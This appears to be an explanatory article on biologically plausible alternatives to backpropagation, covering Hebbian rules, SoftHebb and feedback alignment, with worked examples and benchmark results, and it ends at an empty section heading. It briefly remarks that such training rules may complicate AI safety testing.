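# Biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation: how they work, how far they scale, and what they would change for AI alignment

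## What backpropagation does, and why brains are thought unable to do it

Backpropagation is the algorithm that trains nearly all modern neural networks, from image classifiers to large language models. For every adjustable number in a network, it computes how the network's error would change if that number changed slightly. The training program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, but it is older. Grossberg's *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020) credits Amari, Werbos and Parker, among others, with developing it from the 1970s on.

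Brains also learn by changing the strength of connections. Most neuroscientists doubt that a brain could run backpropagation as it stands, and since the late 1980s researchers have looked for learning rules that a brain could run, called biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation. These rules interest neuroscientists as theories of the brain and some engineers as a way to build AI. They also raise a question for AI safety. Nearly all current methods for inspecting, correcting and testing AI systems were developed on networks trained with backpropagation, and they may not work as well on networks trained by other rules.

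### Networks, losses and gradients

An artificial neuron, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activity. The weights represent synapses, the junctions through which biological neurons affect one another, and a large weight corresponds to a strong synapse. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), the output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

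Training such a network requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired output, or target. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* uses the common picture of a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights, the height of the ground is the loss, and training is a walk downhill. The gradient gives the slope as a list of derivatives, one per weight. Each derivative is the change in the loss per unit of change in that weight, when the change is very small. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. The step's size depends on the learning rate, a multiplier the designer chooses.

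The gradient is hardest to find for weights far from the output. An output unit's activity can be compared with a target, but a hidden unit has no target, and its effect on the answer passes through every later layer. Working out how much each weight contributed to the error is called credit assignment. One way to do it is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the loss fell, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for every step of learning. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives at once, using about as much computation as two extra runs.

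### The backpropagation equations

Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, gives the standard form for a plain layered network. Number the layers from 1 to L and let a₀ be the input. In the forward pass, each layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ  and then  aₖ = σ(zₖ)

Here Wₖ is the matrix of weights leading into layer k, bₖ is a list of constants called biases, and σ is the fixed function each unit applies. The last layer omits σ, so the network's output is z at layer L. The computer stores every zₖ and aₖ as it computes them.

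The backward pass computes an error signal δₖ for each layer, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to zₖ. In words, δₖ states how fast the loss would rise if the summed input to each unit in that layer rose. At the output it comes straight from the loss. For every earlier layer it comes from the layer after it:

δₖ = (Wₖ₊₁ᵀ δₖ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₖ)

The symbol ᵀ marks the transpose, which is the same table of weights read in the opposite direction. In the forward pass a unit sends its activity out along its connections. In the backward pass it collects the errors of all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The factor σ′(zₖ) is the slope of the unit's function, so a unit whose activity would barely respond to a change of input receives little of the error, and ⊙ means that the multiplication goes unit by unit. The derivatives for the weights follow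 at once:

derivative for Wₖ = δₖ aₖ₋₁ᵀ

The derivative for any connection is the error at the receiving unit times the activity at the sending unit. The derivative for a bias is δₖ.

The smallest network with a hidden unit has two weights in series, w1 and w2. Let the input be 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, with no biases and a σ that leaves its input unchanged. The hidden activity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (2 − 1)² = 0.5.

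The backward pass starts at the output, where the error signal for this loss is the output minus the target, 1 − 2 = −1. Multiplying it by the hidden activity, 0.5, gives a derivative of −0.5 for w2. Learning moves against the gradient, so the change to w2 is +0.5 before the learning rate is applied. The error signal at the hidden unit is w2 times the output error, 2 × −1 = −2. Multiplying that by the input, 1, gives a derivative of −2 for w1, so the change to w1 is +2. As a check, raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4802, a drop of about twice the increase in w1.

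The change to w1 is four times as large as the change to w2 because w2 doubles the effect of a change to w1 on the output, while the hidden activity of 0.5 halves the effect of a change to w2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, the output rises to 1.435 and the loss falls to about 0.16. With a learning rate of 1, both weights become 2.5, the output overshoots to 6.25 and the loss jumps to about 9. The steps have to be small because the gradient describes the slope only at the current weights.

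### The biological objections

Neuroscientists objected within a few years. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on the structure of DNA, judged most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects" in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). Quanta Magazine quotes him on learning in particular: "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation." This view rests on several separate difficulties.

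The best known of them concerns the factor of 2 in the hidden unit's error, which is w2. In a brain, w2 would be the strength of a synapse onto the output neuron, and synapses generally carry signals one way only. An error travelling back would need its own return connection. The strength of that connection would have to be exactly 2, and would have to change whenever w2 did so that the two stayed equal. No known biological mechanism copies synaptic strengths from one connection to another, and this is called the weight transport problem. The Stanford neuroscientist Daniel Yamins told Quanta that a neuron can use its own synapses, but not "some other neuron's set of synaptic weights". The return connection would also need the same sign as w2. If w2 were −2, the output would be −1, and the correct change to w1 would be −6 instead of +2.

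The objection goes back to the 1980s, when Grossberg (1987) compared backpropagation with other models of cognition in *Competitive Learning*. He later called weight transport non-local, meaning that the network has no pathway to carry the needed quantity from where it arises to where learning uses it. Grossberg has a stake in this, since he presents his own Adaptive Resonance Theory as the remedy, but the anatomy supports him on this point. Scardecchia notes that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but they are not always present, and where they exist, the strengths in the two directions do not match precisely in size or even in sign.

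Backpropagation also needs error signals that can be either positive or negative. In the worked network they are −1 and −2, but with a target of 0 instead of 2 they would be +1 and +2. A firing rate cannot drop below zero, so a neuron has no obvious way to transmit a negative number. It also cannot switch between exciting and inhibiting its neighbours as needed, because under Dale's law a cortical neuron's synapses are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, describe this law as a basic organizing principle of neural tissue. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, accordingly make unsigned error signals one of their criteria for a plausible rule.

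The brain does have one signal that looks like a signed error. Neuroscientists have proposed that dopamine release encodes the difference between expected and actual reward. But dopamine reaches large parts of the brain at once, whereas backpropagation gives every unit a separate number. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, considers such global signals unlikely to be the main driver of credit assignment.

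Backpropagation also works in two phases, first computing an answer and then correcting the weights. The change to w2 depends on the hidden activity of 0.5, so the network must keep that value until the error arrives, and something must switch the whole network from the first phase to the second. The cortex has no known shared signal for such a switch, and it continues to process new input while it learns from what came before.

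A separate channel for errors would remove the need to switch, but layers would still have to wait, because layer k cannot compute its error until layer k+1 has computed its own. In a network of 100 layers, the first layer can update its weights for an example only after the signal has passed forward through the other 99 layers and the error has passed back through them. Engineers call this update locking. It takes up time and memory on a graphics processor, and in living tissue it would require a degree of synchrony that nobody has found.

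Learning from sequences is even harder to explain. To train a network on a sequence, engineers use backpropagation through time, which treats each moment as a further layer and sends the error back through all of them. To do this in a brain, each neuron would have to remember its activity at many past moments and recall these values in the right order. In *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) find it much harder to see how the cortex could do this than ordinary backpropagation. They suspect that the cortex relies on approximations, such as eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent activity at a synapse.

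### The case that brains approximate backpropagation

Lillicrap and colleagues, Hinton among them, nonetheless argue that the cortex may do something close to backpropagation. Their central idea is that a neuron needs no separate error signal, because the difference between its activity before and after feedback arrives could represent its error. This difference can be negative even though firing rates can't, which answers most of the objection about signed errors.

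In the worked network, suppose the output moves a small way toward the target, from 1 to 1.1, and the change travels back along a connection of strength 2. The hidden activity then rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. Each weight changes by the activity on its sending side times the change on its receiving side, which gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for w1 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for w2. Both are exactly a tenth of the backpropagation changes. For this to work, the return connection must have the same strength as the forward one. Lillicrap and colleagues also assume that earlier training has made the feedback reproduce the hidden activity perfectly when the output is left alone. The worked network does not meet that second condition, since its feedback would give 2 × 1 = 2 instead of 0.5, but the arithmetic above uses only the change. The scheme therefore solves the problem of signs but not the problem of weight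 transport.

Other work has weakened the weight transport objection. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and other researchers sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the network still learned, at least on simple problems. Some learning therefore doesn't require exact copies of the forward weights. This makes it more plausible that brains approximate the gradient, though not that they compute it exactly.

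Two other objections were once common but now carry less weight. One was that real neurons communicate in spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, while artificial units exchange continuous values. Lillicrap and colleagues answer that a train of spikes is a noisy signal of an underlying rate, and that gradient descent tolerates a lot of noise as long as the noise is not biased in one direction. They add that a synapse that compared the receiving neuron's rate just before and just after an incoming spike would show something much like spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In this effect, which biologists have measured, the order of two neurons' spikes determines whether the synapse between them strengthens or weakens.

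The other objection was that a brain has no teacher to supply the targets. But backpropagation does not need a teacher, because a network can take its targets from the data. It can predict a hidden part of an input from the rest, or the next moment from the previous one. Language models learn this way when they predict the next piece of a text.

The need for two phases now seems a weaker objection because of the shape of pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex. They have two sets of input branches, basal ones near the cell body and apical ones at the far end of a long trunk. Konrad Kording in 2001, and Blake Richards's group more recently, built models in which the basal branches handle the forward signal and the apical branches handle the error at the same time. The cortex also has circuitry that could control this process. According to Etter, one class of inhibitory cell blocks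 signals from the apical branches, and another class, which responds to reward and attention, suppresses the first and so allows learning.

Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience combines attention and reward in a similar way. Feedback from attention marks the neurons responsible for an action, and a dopamine-like signal then indicates to those neurons whether the outcome was better than expected. He told Quanta Magazine that the mathematics yields "basically the same equation" as backpropagation and that training is only two to three times slower.

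All this shows that a brain could approximate backpropagation, but there is no direct evidence yet that any brain does. Yoshua Bengio, who has proposed rules of this kind himself, thinks the field is "still missing something". Kording presumes that evolution found some way to do it because the ability is so useful, which is a reason to keep looking but not direct evidence. It may be possible to test which learning rule a brain uses. Yamins and his colleagues studied 1,056 artificial networks trained under different rules and found that they could identify the rule from the activity of a subset of the units over time. In principle, recordings from monkeys could supply the same kind of data.

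### Strictly local rules, error-broadcast rules and plausibility

Proposals for replacing backpropagation differ most in the information they use to change a connection. Backpropagation sends an error from the output to earlier layers through the exact transpose of the forward weights. An error-broadcast rule also sends an error from the output to earlier layers, but by a different route. A strictly local rule uses only signals available at the connection or in its layer, with no error sent from later layers.

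The quantities present at w1 are the input of 1, the weight of 0.5 and the hidden activity of 0.5. The weight should change by +2 if the target is 2 and by −2 if the target is 0. Because the three local quantities are the same in both cases, no strictly local rule can follow the gradient of the output loss here unless the designer feeds in the target along with the input. Such a rule has to optimize some other objective, which may or may not help with the task. An error-broadcast rule also receives the error at the output. If the target is 2, the output falls short by 1, and if that error returns to the hidden unit through a connection of strength b, w1 changes by b. With b = 2 this is backpropagation. Any other positive b still moves the weight in the right direction, while a negative b moves it in the wrong one.

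Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between units that are active together, are strictly local. So is the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer has its own objective. Feedback alignment, which uses fixed random return weights, is an error-broadcast rule. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation are not strictly local, although their formulas for changing a weight use only quantities at its two ends. The target has already influenced the activities in those formulas, so the output error still reaches the early layers. In the usual versions of these methods, it gets there through connections of equal strength in both directions, so they do not avoid weight transport by themselves.

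The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions here. Montanari and colleagues call a rule local if it depends only on the two neurons that a synapse joins. Scardecchia also allows a global chemical signal such as dopamine, which would count here as a broadcast error wherever it signals how well the output did. The definition of a strictly local rule used here is broader than both in one respect, because it allows quantities that depend on a whole layer, such as the sum of its squared activities, which are not available at any single synapse.

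Calling a rule "local" is also different from calling it "biologically plausible". One can check whether a rule is local by listing the variables in its formula, but plausibility is a judgement about whether brain tissue could carry out the whole procedure. Lv and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on how to define it. Their own criteria include separate forward and backward weights, local errors, no division into two stages and realistic spiking neurons, as well as the unsigned errors already mentioned. Scardecchia also asks for as little external control as possible and for wiring consistent with known anatomy. A rule could use only the activities of the two neurons at each synapse and still be implausible because it needs an outside controller to switch the whole network between phases at the right moment.

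Even a learning rule taken directly from biology can fail to be biologically plausible. Programmers usually implement spike-timing-dependent plasticity as one simple formula applied to every synapse. Lv and colleagues observe that in living tissue, the effect of this plasticity differs between excitatory and inhibitory neurons and between species, and varies with the synapse's position on the neuron and the chemicals around it. They doubt that the formula, as people use it, is biologically plausible.

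The mismatch runs the other way too, since dopamine is a global signal and brains have it. A network can also have realistic spiking neurons but learn through a smoothed version of backpropagation, which is how engineers train the larger spiking networks. For that reason, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, grade a model's biological realism separately for how it computes and how it learns.

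### The benchmarks

Al Mubasher and Awad also find that the largest working systems still learn by backpropagation or methods closely derived from it. Claims that some other rule can compete are usually based on a few standard tests.

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. A classifier with no hidden layer gets about 92 percent right, so a good score is weak evidence that a learning rule can train hidden layers. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, and random guessing scores 10 percent. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among its five best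 guesses. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. Two perplexity figures are comparable only when both models predict the same text, split into the same units.

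## Hebbian rules: strengthening connections between units that are active together

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. The usual summary is "neurons that fire together wire together". As a formula, the change to a weight w is

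Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit and η is the learning rate.

In the worked network, leaving out the learning rate, Hebb's rule changes w1 by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and w2 by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Backpropagation would change them by +2 and +0.5 if the target is 2, and by −2 and −0.5 if the target is 0. Hebb's rule makes the same changes for either target because its formula doesn't include the target. Holding the output at the target, called clamping, affects only the update to the last weight. With the output clamped to 2, w2 changes by 0.5 × 2 = 1, but w1 still changes by 0.5 because the hidden unit's activity doesn't depend on the target.

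The rule is also unstable. A larger weight produces a larger activity, which in turn produces a larger change. At a learning rate of 0.1, each showing of the same input multiplies w1 by 1.1, and after 50 showings w1 has grown from 0.5 to about 59. In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added a term that shrinks the weight whenever the receiving unit is active:

Δw = η y (x − y w)

For w1 the input is 1 and the activity equals the weight, so the change is w1 × (1 − w1²) before multiplying by the learning rate. This is 0.375 when w1 is 0.5, zero when w1 is 1, and −6 when w1 is 2. When a unit has many inputs that average zero, the squares of its weights come to sum to 1, and the weights align with the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

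Oja's rule stops the weights from growing without limit, but it still doesn't use the target. In the worked network it drives both weights to 1, so the output ends at 1, where it started, and the loss for a target of 2 is still 0.5. Whether the main direction of variation helps with a task depends on the data. In a set of photographs it might be overall brightness, which helps little in telling a cat from a truck.

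### Spike timing and reward

Hebb's idea implies an order, since a neuron can help fire another only if it is active first. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, as *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* describes it, a synapse strengthens when its input arrives just before the receiving neuron spikes and weakens when the input arrives just after. *Syn2Logic* (2026), a paper on designing brain-like chips, gives a typical formula. Each neuron has a trace that jumps by 1 when it spikes and then decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When the receiving neuron spikes, the weight rises by 0.01 times the sender's trace, and when the sending neuron spikes, the weight falls by 0.01 times the receiver's trace. An input 10 milliseconds before the output spike adds about 0.006 to the weight, and the reverse order subtracts the same amount, while a gap of 100 milliseconds produces almost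 no change.

Timing tells a synapse something about cause and effect between two neurons, but not whether the animal did the right thing. That information often arrives seconds later. Three-factor rules deal with the delay by splitting the change into two steps, which Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, set out. When two neurons are active together, the synapse between them acquires an eligibility trace e, which fades. The weight changes only if a third signal M arrives before the trace has gone:

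Δw = e M

M might be a pulse of dopamine. A negative M reverses the change. Gerstner and colleagues reviewed experiments on the striatum, cortex and hippocampus that provide direct physiological evidence for traces lasting on the order of seconds.

One number for the whole network is still very little information. *Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity through Spike Agreement* (2026) includes a simple version in which M is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the worked network, an output of 1 is wrong whether the target is 2 or 0, so w1 would fall by 0.5 either way, although it should rise when the target is 2. Broadcasting the signed shortfall, which is +1 for a target of 2 and −1 for a target of 0, changes w1 in the right direction in both cases, but only because w2 is positive. If w2 were −2 and the target were 2, the shortfall would be +3, and the rule would raise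 w1 by 1.5 when it should fall by 6.

Rewards can still train such a network by trial and error. If activities vary at random and M reflects how each reward compares with the expected one, the network gradually comes to favour the variations that led to higher rewards. But as the number of units grows, it gets harder to tell which variation was responsible. Al Mubasher and Awad note that Thomas Miconi trained recurrent networks on cognitive tasks in this way, yet they list "No deep credit assignment" as a limitation of the whole family of three-factor rules. Similarly, *Reward-Modulated Local Learning in Spiking Encoders* (2026) reports that spiking networks trained with gradients typically outperform those that use strictly local timing rules.

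The terms "three-factor" and "Hebbian" are broad. Gerstner and colleagues also allow the third factor to differ from neuron to neuron, so standard backpropagation fits the three-factor formula. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, designed a network whose weight changes are products of an incoming activity and a feedback activity. They proved that these changes equal those of backpropagation when the forward and feedback weights match. Predictive coding also uses such products, with an error as one of the factors. Miličević and Grbić (2025), in *NM-Hebb*, only add a Hebbian penalty to an ordinary loss and train the network by gradient descent. Whether a Hebbian method replaces backpropagation therefore depends on how it computes each factor.

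### Competition and SoftHebb

If every unit in a layer follows Oja's rule on the same inputs, all the units learn the same thing. Competitive learning makes them differ. In the "hard" winner-take-all version, only the unit with the strongest response to an input learns from it, so each unit comes to specialise in the inputs it wins. In the "soft" version, the other units keep some activity. Many neurons in the cortex inhibit their neighbours, which could produce this kind of competition.

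Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, explained why such a layer might discover useful categories without labels. They assumed that each input comes from one of a known number of hidden causes, and proved that a layer with soft competition and a Hebbian rule learns to estimate the probability of each cause. If the causes match the labelled classes, the layer also reduces the standard classification loss without using labels. The proof also assumes that the parts of an input vary independently of one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not, so the proof motivates the method but does not guarantee that it will work on photographs.

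Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, extended SoftHebb to several layers. Each unit k first adds up its weighted inputs to get a total uₖ. A function called softmax then turns the totals in the layer into shares that sum to 1:

yₖ = e^(uₖ/τ) / Σₗ e^(uₗ/τ)

A lower temperature τ gives the largest total a larger share. The weight from input i to unit k then changes by

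Δwᵢₖ = η yₖ (xᵢ − uₖ wᵢₖ)

This is Oja's rule with the first activity replaced by the unit's share of the competition. Journé and colleagues reverse the sign of the change for every unit except the most active one, so the losing units move away from the input. Suppose two units have totals of 2 and 1, τ is 1, and each has a weight of 0.2 from an input of 1. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Before the learning rate is applied, the winner's weight rises by 0.44 and the loser's falls by 0.22.

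The units are convolutional, so each applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The layers train one at a time. The first layer trains on a single pass through the images, then its weights freeze and the second layer learns from its outputs. Each layer halves the resolution of the image and has four times as many units as the layer before. After the last Hebbian layer has trained, a classifier with no hidden layers learns from labels to classify images using that layer's outputs. The classifier's training uses a gradient, but no error enters the Hebbian layers, so their rule is strictly local.

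SoftHebb reached 80.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 84.0 percent for backpropagation in the same network. Much of that score comes from the architecture. With a single convolutional layer, fixed random weights gave 63.9 percent, SoftHebb 71.1 percent and backpropagation 72.4 percent. The older hard competition gave 62.7 percent, slightly worse than the random weights. On STL-10, a set of photographs with few labels, the full SoftHebb network outperformed backpropagation, 76.2 percent to 74.5 percent, because it could learn from the unlabelled pictures, which purely supervised training could not use.

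On ImageNet, SoftHebb reached 27.3 percent top-1 accuracy, about twice the 14.0 percent of random weights, but Journé and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train the same network with backpropagation. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later made that comparison and reported 26.1 percent for SoftHebb and 58.8 percent for backpropagation. The gap had grown from 4 points on ten classes to 33 points on a thousand. A likely reason is that each layer settles on its features without information about which ones separate the classes, and later layers cannot send a correction back.

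The design is also hard to make deeper. Each layer of the ImageNet network is four times as wide as the one before, growing from 48 convolutional units in the first layer to 12,288 in the fifth. At that rate, a tenth layer would need more than 12 million. Hua and colleagues found that changing the widths or the activation function can sharply reduce SoftHebb's accuracy. Journé and colleagues note that they tested SoftHebb only on images and with at most six layers.

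Newer systems have not improved much on SoftHebb's CIFAR-10 result. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu, 2026) combined several local rules with fixed filters modelled on early vision and reached 80.1 percent accuracy, 5.7 points below a backpropagation network of the same size. The same system with no learning in its layers scored 61.4 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap to backpropagation was 7.5 points.

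*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, November 2026) reached 80.7 percent by using labels to train the hidden layers. Every unit in every layer is assigned to a class. If the network gets an image wrong, or right by too small a margin, the rule adds the Hebbian product (input times output) for units of the correct class and subtracts it for units of the strongest wrong class. An input of 2 and an output of 3 give +6 or −6, and an optimizer then sets the size of the step. No error passes from layer to layer, but the signs depend on the scores of the whole network, so this is a crude error-broadcast rule and not a strictly local one. Loverich tested nothing larger than CIFAR-10.

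### Adding the sign of the gradient

To address SoftHebb's weakness on ImageNet, Hua and colleagues kept its competitive rule to set the size of each weight change and added a global signal to set the direction. Their top-1 accuracies on ImageNet are far higher than those of earlier Hebbian methods. The second column gives the best purely local Hebbian rule they tested on each network.

| Network | Local Hebbian rule | Hebbian rule with global signal | Backpropagation |
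|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb's network | 26.1% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| FastHebb's network | 19.4% | 50.8% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | not tested | 65.6% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-18 | not tested | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 | not tested | 73.1% | 76.0% |

The last three are standard image networks designed for backpropagation, and the gap on them is about 3 to 6 points. The method also trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10 to 87.0 percent accuracy.

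Hua and colleagues compare the global signal to dopamine, which can reverse the direction of a synaptic change. But unlike dopamine, this signal is computed separately for each weight. Their algorithm runs the network forward, computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each weight, and keeps only the derivative's sign. They describe the signal as "the sign of the backpropagated gradient" and use it because artificial networks have no equivalent of the brain's own feedback.

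In the worked network with a target of 2, both derivatives are negative, so both weights should rise. The Hebbian part sets the size of each change. With one unit per layer there is no competition, so each unit's share is 1 and the size is the absolute value of x − y w. This raises w1 by |1 − 0.5 × 0.5| = 0.75 and w2 by |0.5 − 1 × 2| = 1.5, whereas backpropagation would have raised them by 2 and 0.5. The directions are the same, but finding the direction for w1 requires knowing the sign of w2. In a larger network, even the sign of a hidden unit's error depends on the sizes of the later weights.

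The method therefore does not replace backpropagation, because every learning step still needs a complete backward pass, with its weight transport and update locking. The Hebbian part does contribute something. Keeping the signs but making all steps the same size lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.4 to 81.0 percent in SoftHebb's network and from 86.7 to 63.2 percent in a 20-layer ResNet. But that comparison left out momentum and the other aids normally used in sign-based training, so it may overstate the benefit of the Hebbian step sizes.

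### Hebbian memory in a language model

Hebb's rule can also serve as a short-term memory in a network that learns by other means. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, built a language model of this kind at the company Pathway. It has one set of weights that backpropagation trains and that then stay fixed, and a second set of connections that change while the model reads. When activity in neuron i leads to activity in neuron j, the connection between them grows by the product of the two activities. If neuron i becomes active again later in the text, it passes a signal to j in proportion to that strength. The connections thus hold a record of what has occurred together so far, and they do the job that attention does in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. (The version that Kosowski and colleagues trained stores this record in a compressed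 form.)

At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the Dragon Hatchling performed about as well as transformers built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, when trained on the same data. Some of its memory is also readable. For example, one connection strengthened when a text mentioned a currency, in English or French. Connections that change during use also raise questions for safety testing, because the model keeps changing while it is being tested.

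Kosowski and colleagues then tried training the model without backpropagation through time. They stopped the error from travelling back through the memory to earlier points in the text, but still let it pass down through the layers at each point. The model learned some English but lost the ability to match concepts between languages when translating. Its loss on English text was between 0.75 and 1.05, whereas predicting each letter from only the one before it would give about 2.4. Models with full training do better even when they predict English without using the source sentence, with a loss of about 0.65, and reach about 0.36 when they translate from Spanish. These experiments were preliminary, and the design had not been tuned for this kind of training, but they suggest that the Hebbian memory needs backpropagation through time to train the fixed weights to store useful information.

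## Feedback alignment: sending the error back through random or learned connections

The Hebbian method that came closest to backpropagation on ImageNet used the sign of the gradient, which still takes a full backward pass through the forward weights. Feedback alignment keeps the backward pass but sends the error through different weights. Before training, the programmer fills a matrix Bₖ₊₁ with random numbers for each pair of neighbouring layers and never changes it. The error then travels back by

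δₖ = (Bₖ₊₁ δₖ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₖ)

This is the backpropagation equation with Bₖ₊₁ in place of the transpose of Wₖ₊₁. The forward pass and the formula that turns each δₖ into a weight change stay the same. The last layer needs no feedback, so its weight change is the one backpropagation would make. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which appeared in a journal in 2016.

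Two years later came a version with no chain of layers in the backward pass. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error e straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix:

δₖ = (Bₖ e) ⊙ σ′(zₖ)

In direct feedback alignment, no layer waits for another layer's error, so all the layers can update at once when the forward pass ends. Both methods are error-broadcast rules, and both completely solve the weight transport problem because the return connections contain no information about the forward weights. They still need errors that can be positive or negative, and a pathway that carries those errors without disturbing the forward activities.

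### Why random feedback can work

The worked network has only one hidden unit, so the two methods are identical there. Suppose the return connection has a strength of −0.3, where backpropagation would use 2. The output is 1 below the target, so feedback alignment changes w1 by −0.3 × 1 = −0.3 before the learning rate is applied. Backpropagation would change it by +2. The change to w2 is correct, at +0.5, but it is too small to offset the wrong change to w1, so the output moves away from the target.

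As long as the output is below 2, w1 keeps falling, and it soon passes below zero. The change to w2 is the shortfall times the hidden activity, which equals w1 here. Once w1 is negative, w2 falls too, until it is also negative. With very small steps, the weights pass through these points:

| Stage | w1 | w2 | Output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| w1 reaches zero | 0.00 | 2.42 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
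| Largest error | −0.70 | 1.61 | −1.12 | 3.12 |
| w2 reaches zero | −1.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| End | −1.50 | −1.33 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The loss rises from 0.5 to almost 4.9 before it falls to zero. By the end, w2 has the same sign as the feedback weight, so an error sent back through the feedback weight now moves w1 in the right direction. The method is called "feedback alignment" because the forward weight aligns with the fixed feedback weight during training.

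A short calculation shows why this happens. For a small shortfall e, w1 changes by b × e and w2 by w1 × e, where b is the feedback weight. So w1² − 2 × b × w2 stays constant during training, at 1.45 in this example. As w1 moves further from zero, b × w2 must increase too, and once w1² exceeds 1.45, b × w2 is positive, so b and w2 have the same sign. Lillicrap and colleagues proved a matrix version of this relation for linear networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, the feedback is useful if, on average, it pushes the hidden layer within 90 degrees of the direction in which backpropagation would push it.

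The output can also reach the target without any alignment. If the example network starts at w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 1, the output reaches 2 when both weights are about 1.41. The feedback still has the wrong sign, and only the changes to w2 have reduced the error. Lillicrap and colleagues found that only a small region of starting weights leads to such solutions and that starting near zero avoids that region. Still, a low error alone does not show that the feedback has trained the hidden layers.

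The first results were encouraging. On MNIST, a network with 1,000 hidden units had an error rate of 2.1 percent with feedback alignment and 2.4 percent with backpropagation. With feedback alignment, the error rate was still only 2.4 percent after Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections. The angle between the two rules' updates to the hidden layer started near 90 degrees and shrank during training.

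Nøkland tested whether direct feedback could train an early layer that started with poor weights. He froze the first of three hidden layers at random weights and trained the others with backpropagation until the training error was about 5 percent. He then unfroze the first layer and trained it with direct feedback alignment. The error first rose, as it does in the worked network, and then fell to zero in about 50 passes through the data. In fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous one, direct feedback alignment was almost as accurate as backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR.

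### Align, then memorise

The network worked through above has to fit only one example. A real network's later weights have to suit both the task and the feedback, and these demands can conflict. In *Align, then memorise*, Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020) studied how training resolves the conflict. They trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network with random weights and derived equations that predict the test error throughout training.

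In the first phase, the output weights grow in the direction of the feedback weights. The hidden layer then receives almost the same updates as it would under backpropagation, but the output weights only match a random pattern, and the test error stops falling. In the second phase, the output weights become somewhat less aligned with the feedback weights as they fit the data. Many settings of the weights fit equally well, and training ends at the one most closely aligned with the feedback weights. In the worked network, for example, weights of 1.5 and 1.33 give the same output as −1.5 and −1.33, and a negative feedback weight leads to the second pair.

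Four-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 behave similarly. Refinetti and colleagues trained several networks from different starting weights and measured the cosine of the angle between their final weight vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Backpropagation produced unrelated final weights, with cosines of at most 0.01. Direct feedback alignment gave cosines between 0.5 and 1 when the networks used the same feedback matrices.

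This account also explains why extra units help. Some units, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), output zero for any negative input, so flipping the signs of the weights on both sides of the unit changes the result. If the teacher has two such units with positive output weights, the student needs at least two units whose random feedback is positive. The chance of this is 25 percent for a student with two units and more than 96 percent for a student with eight.

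### Failure on ImageNet

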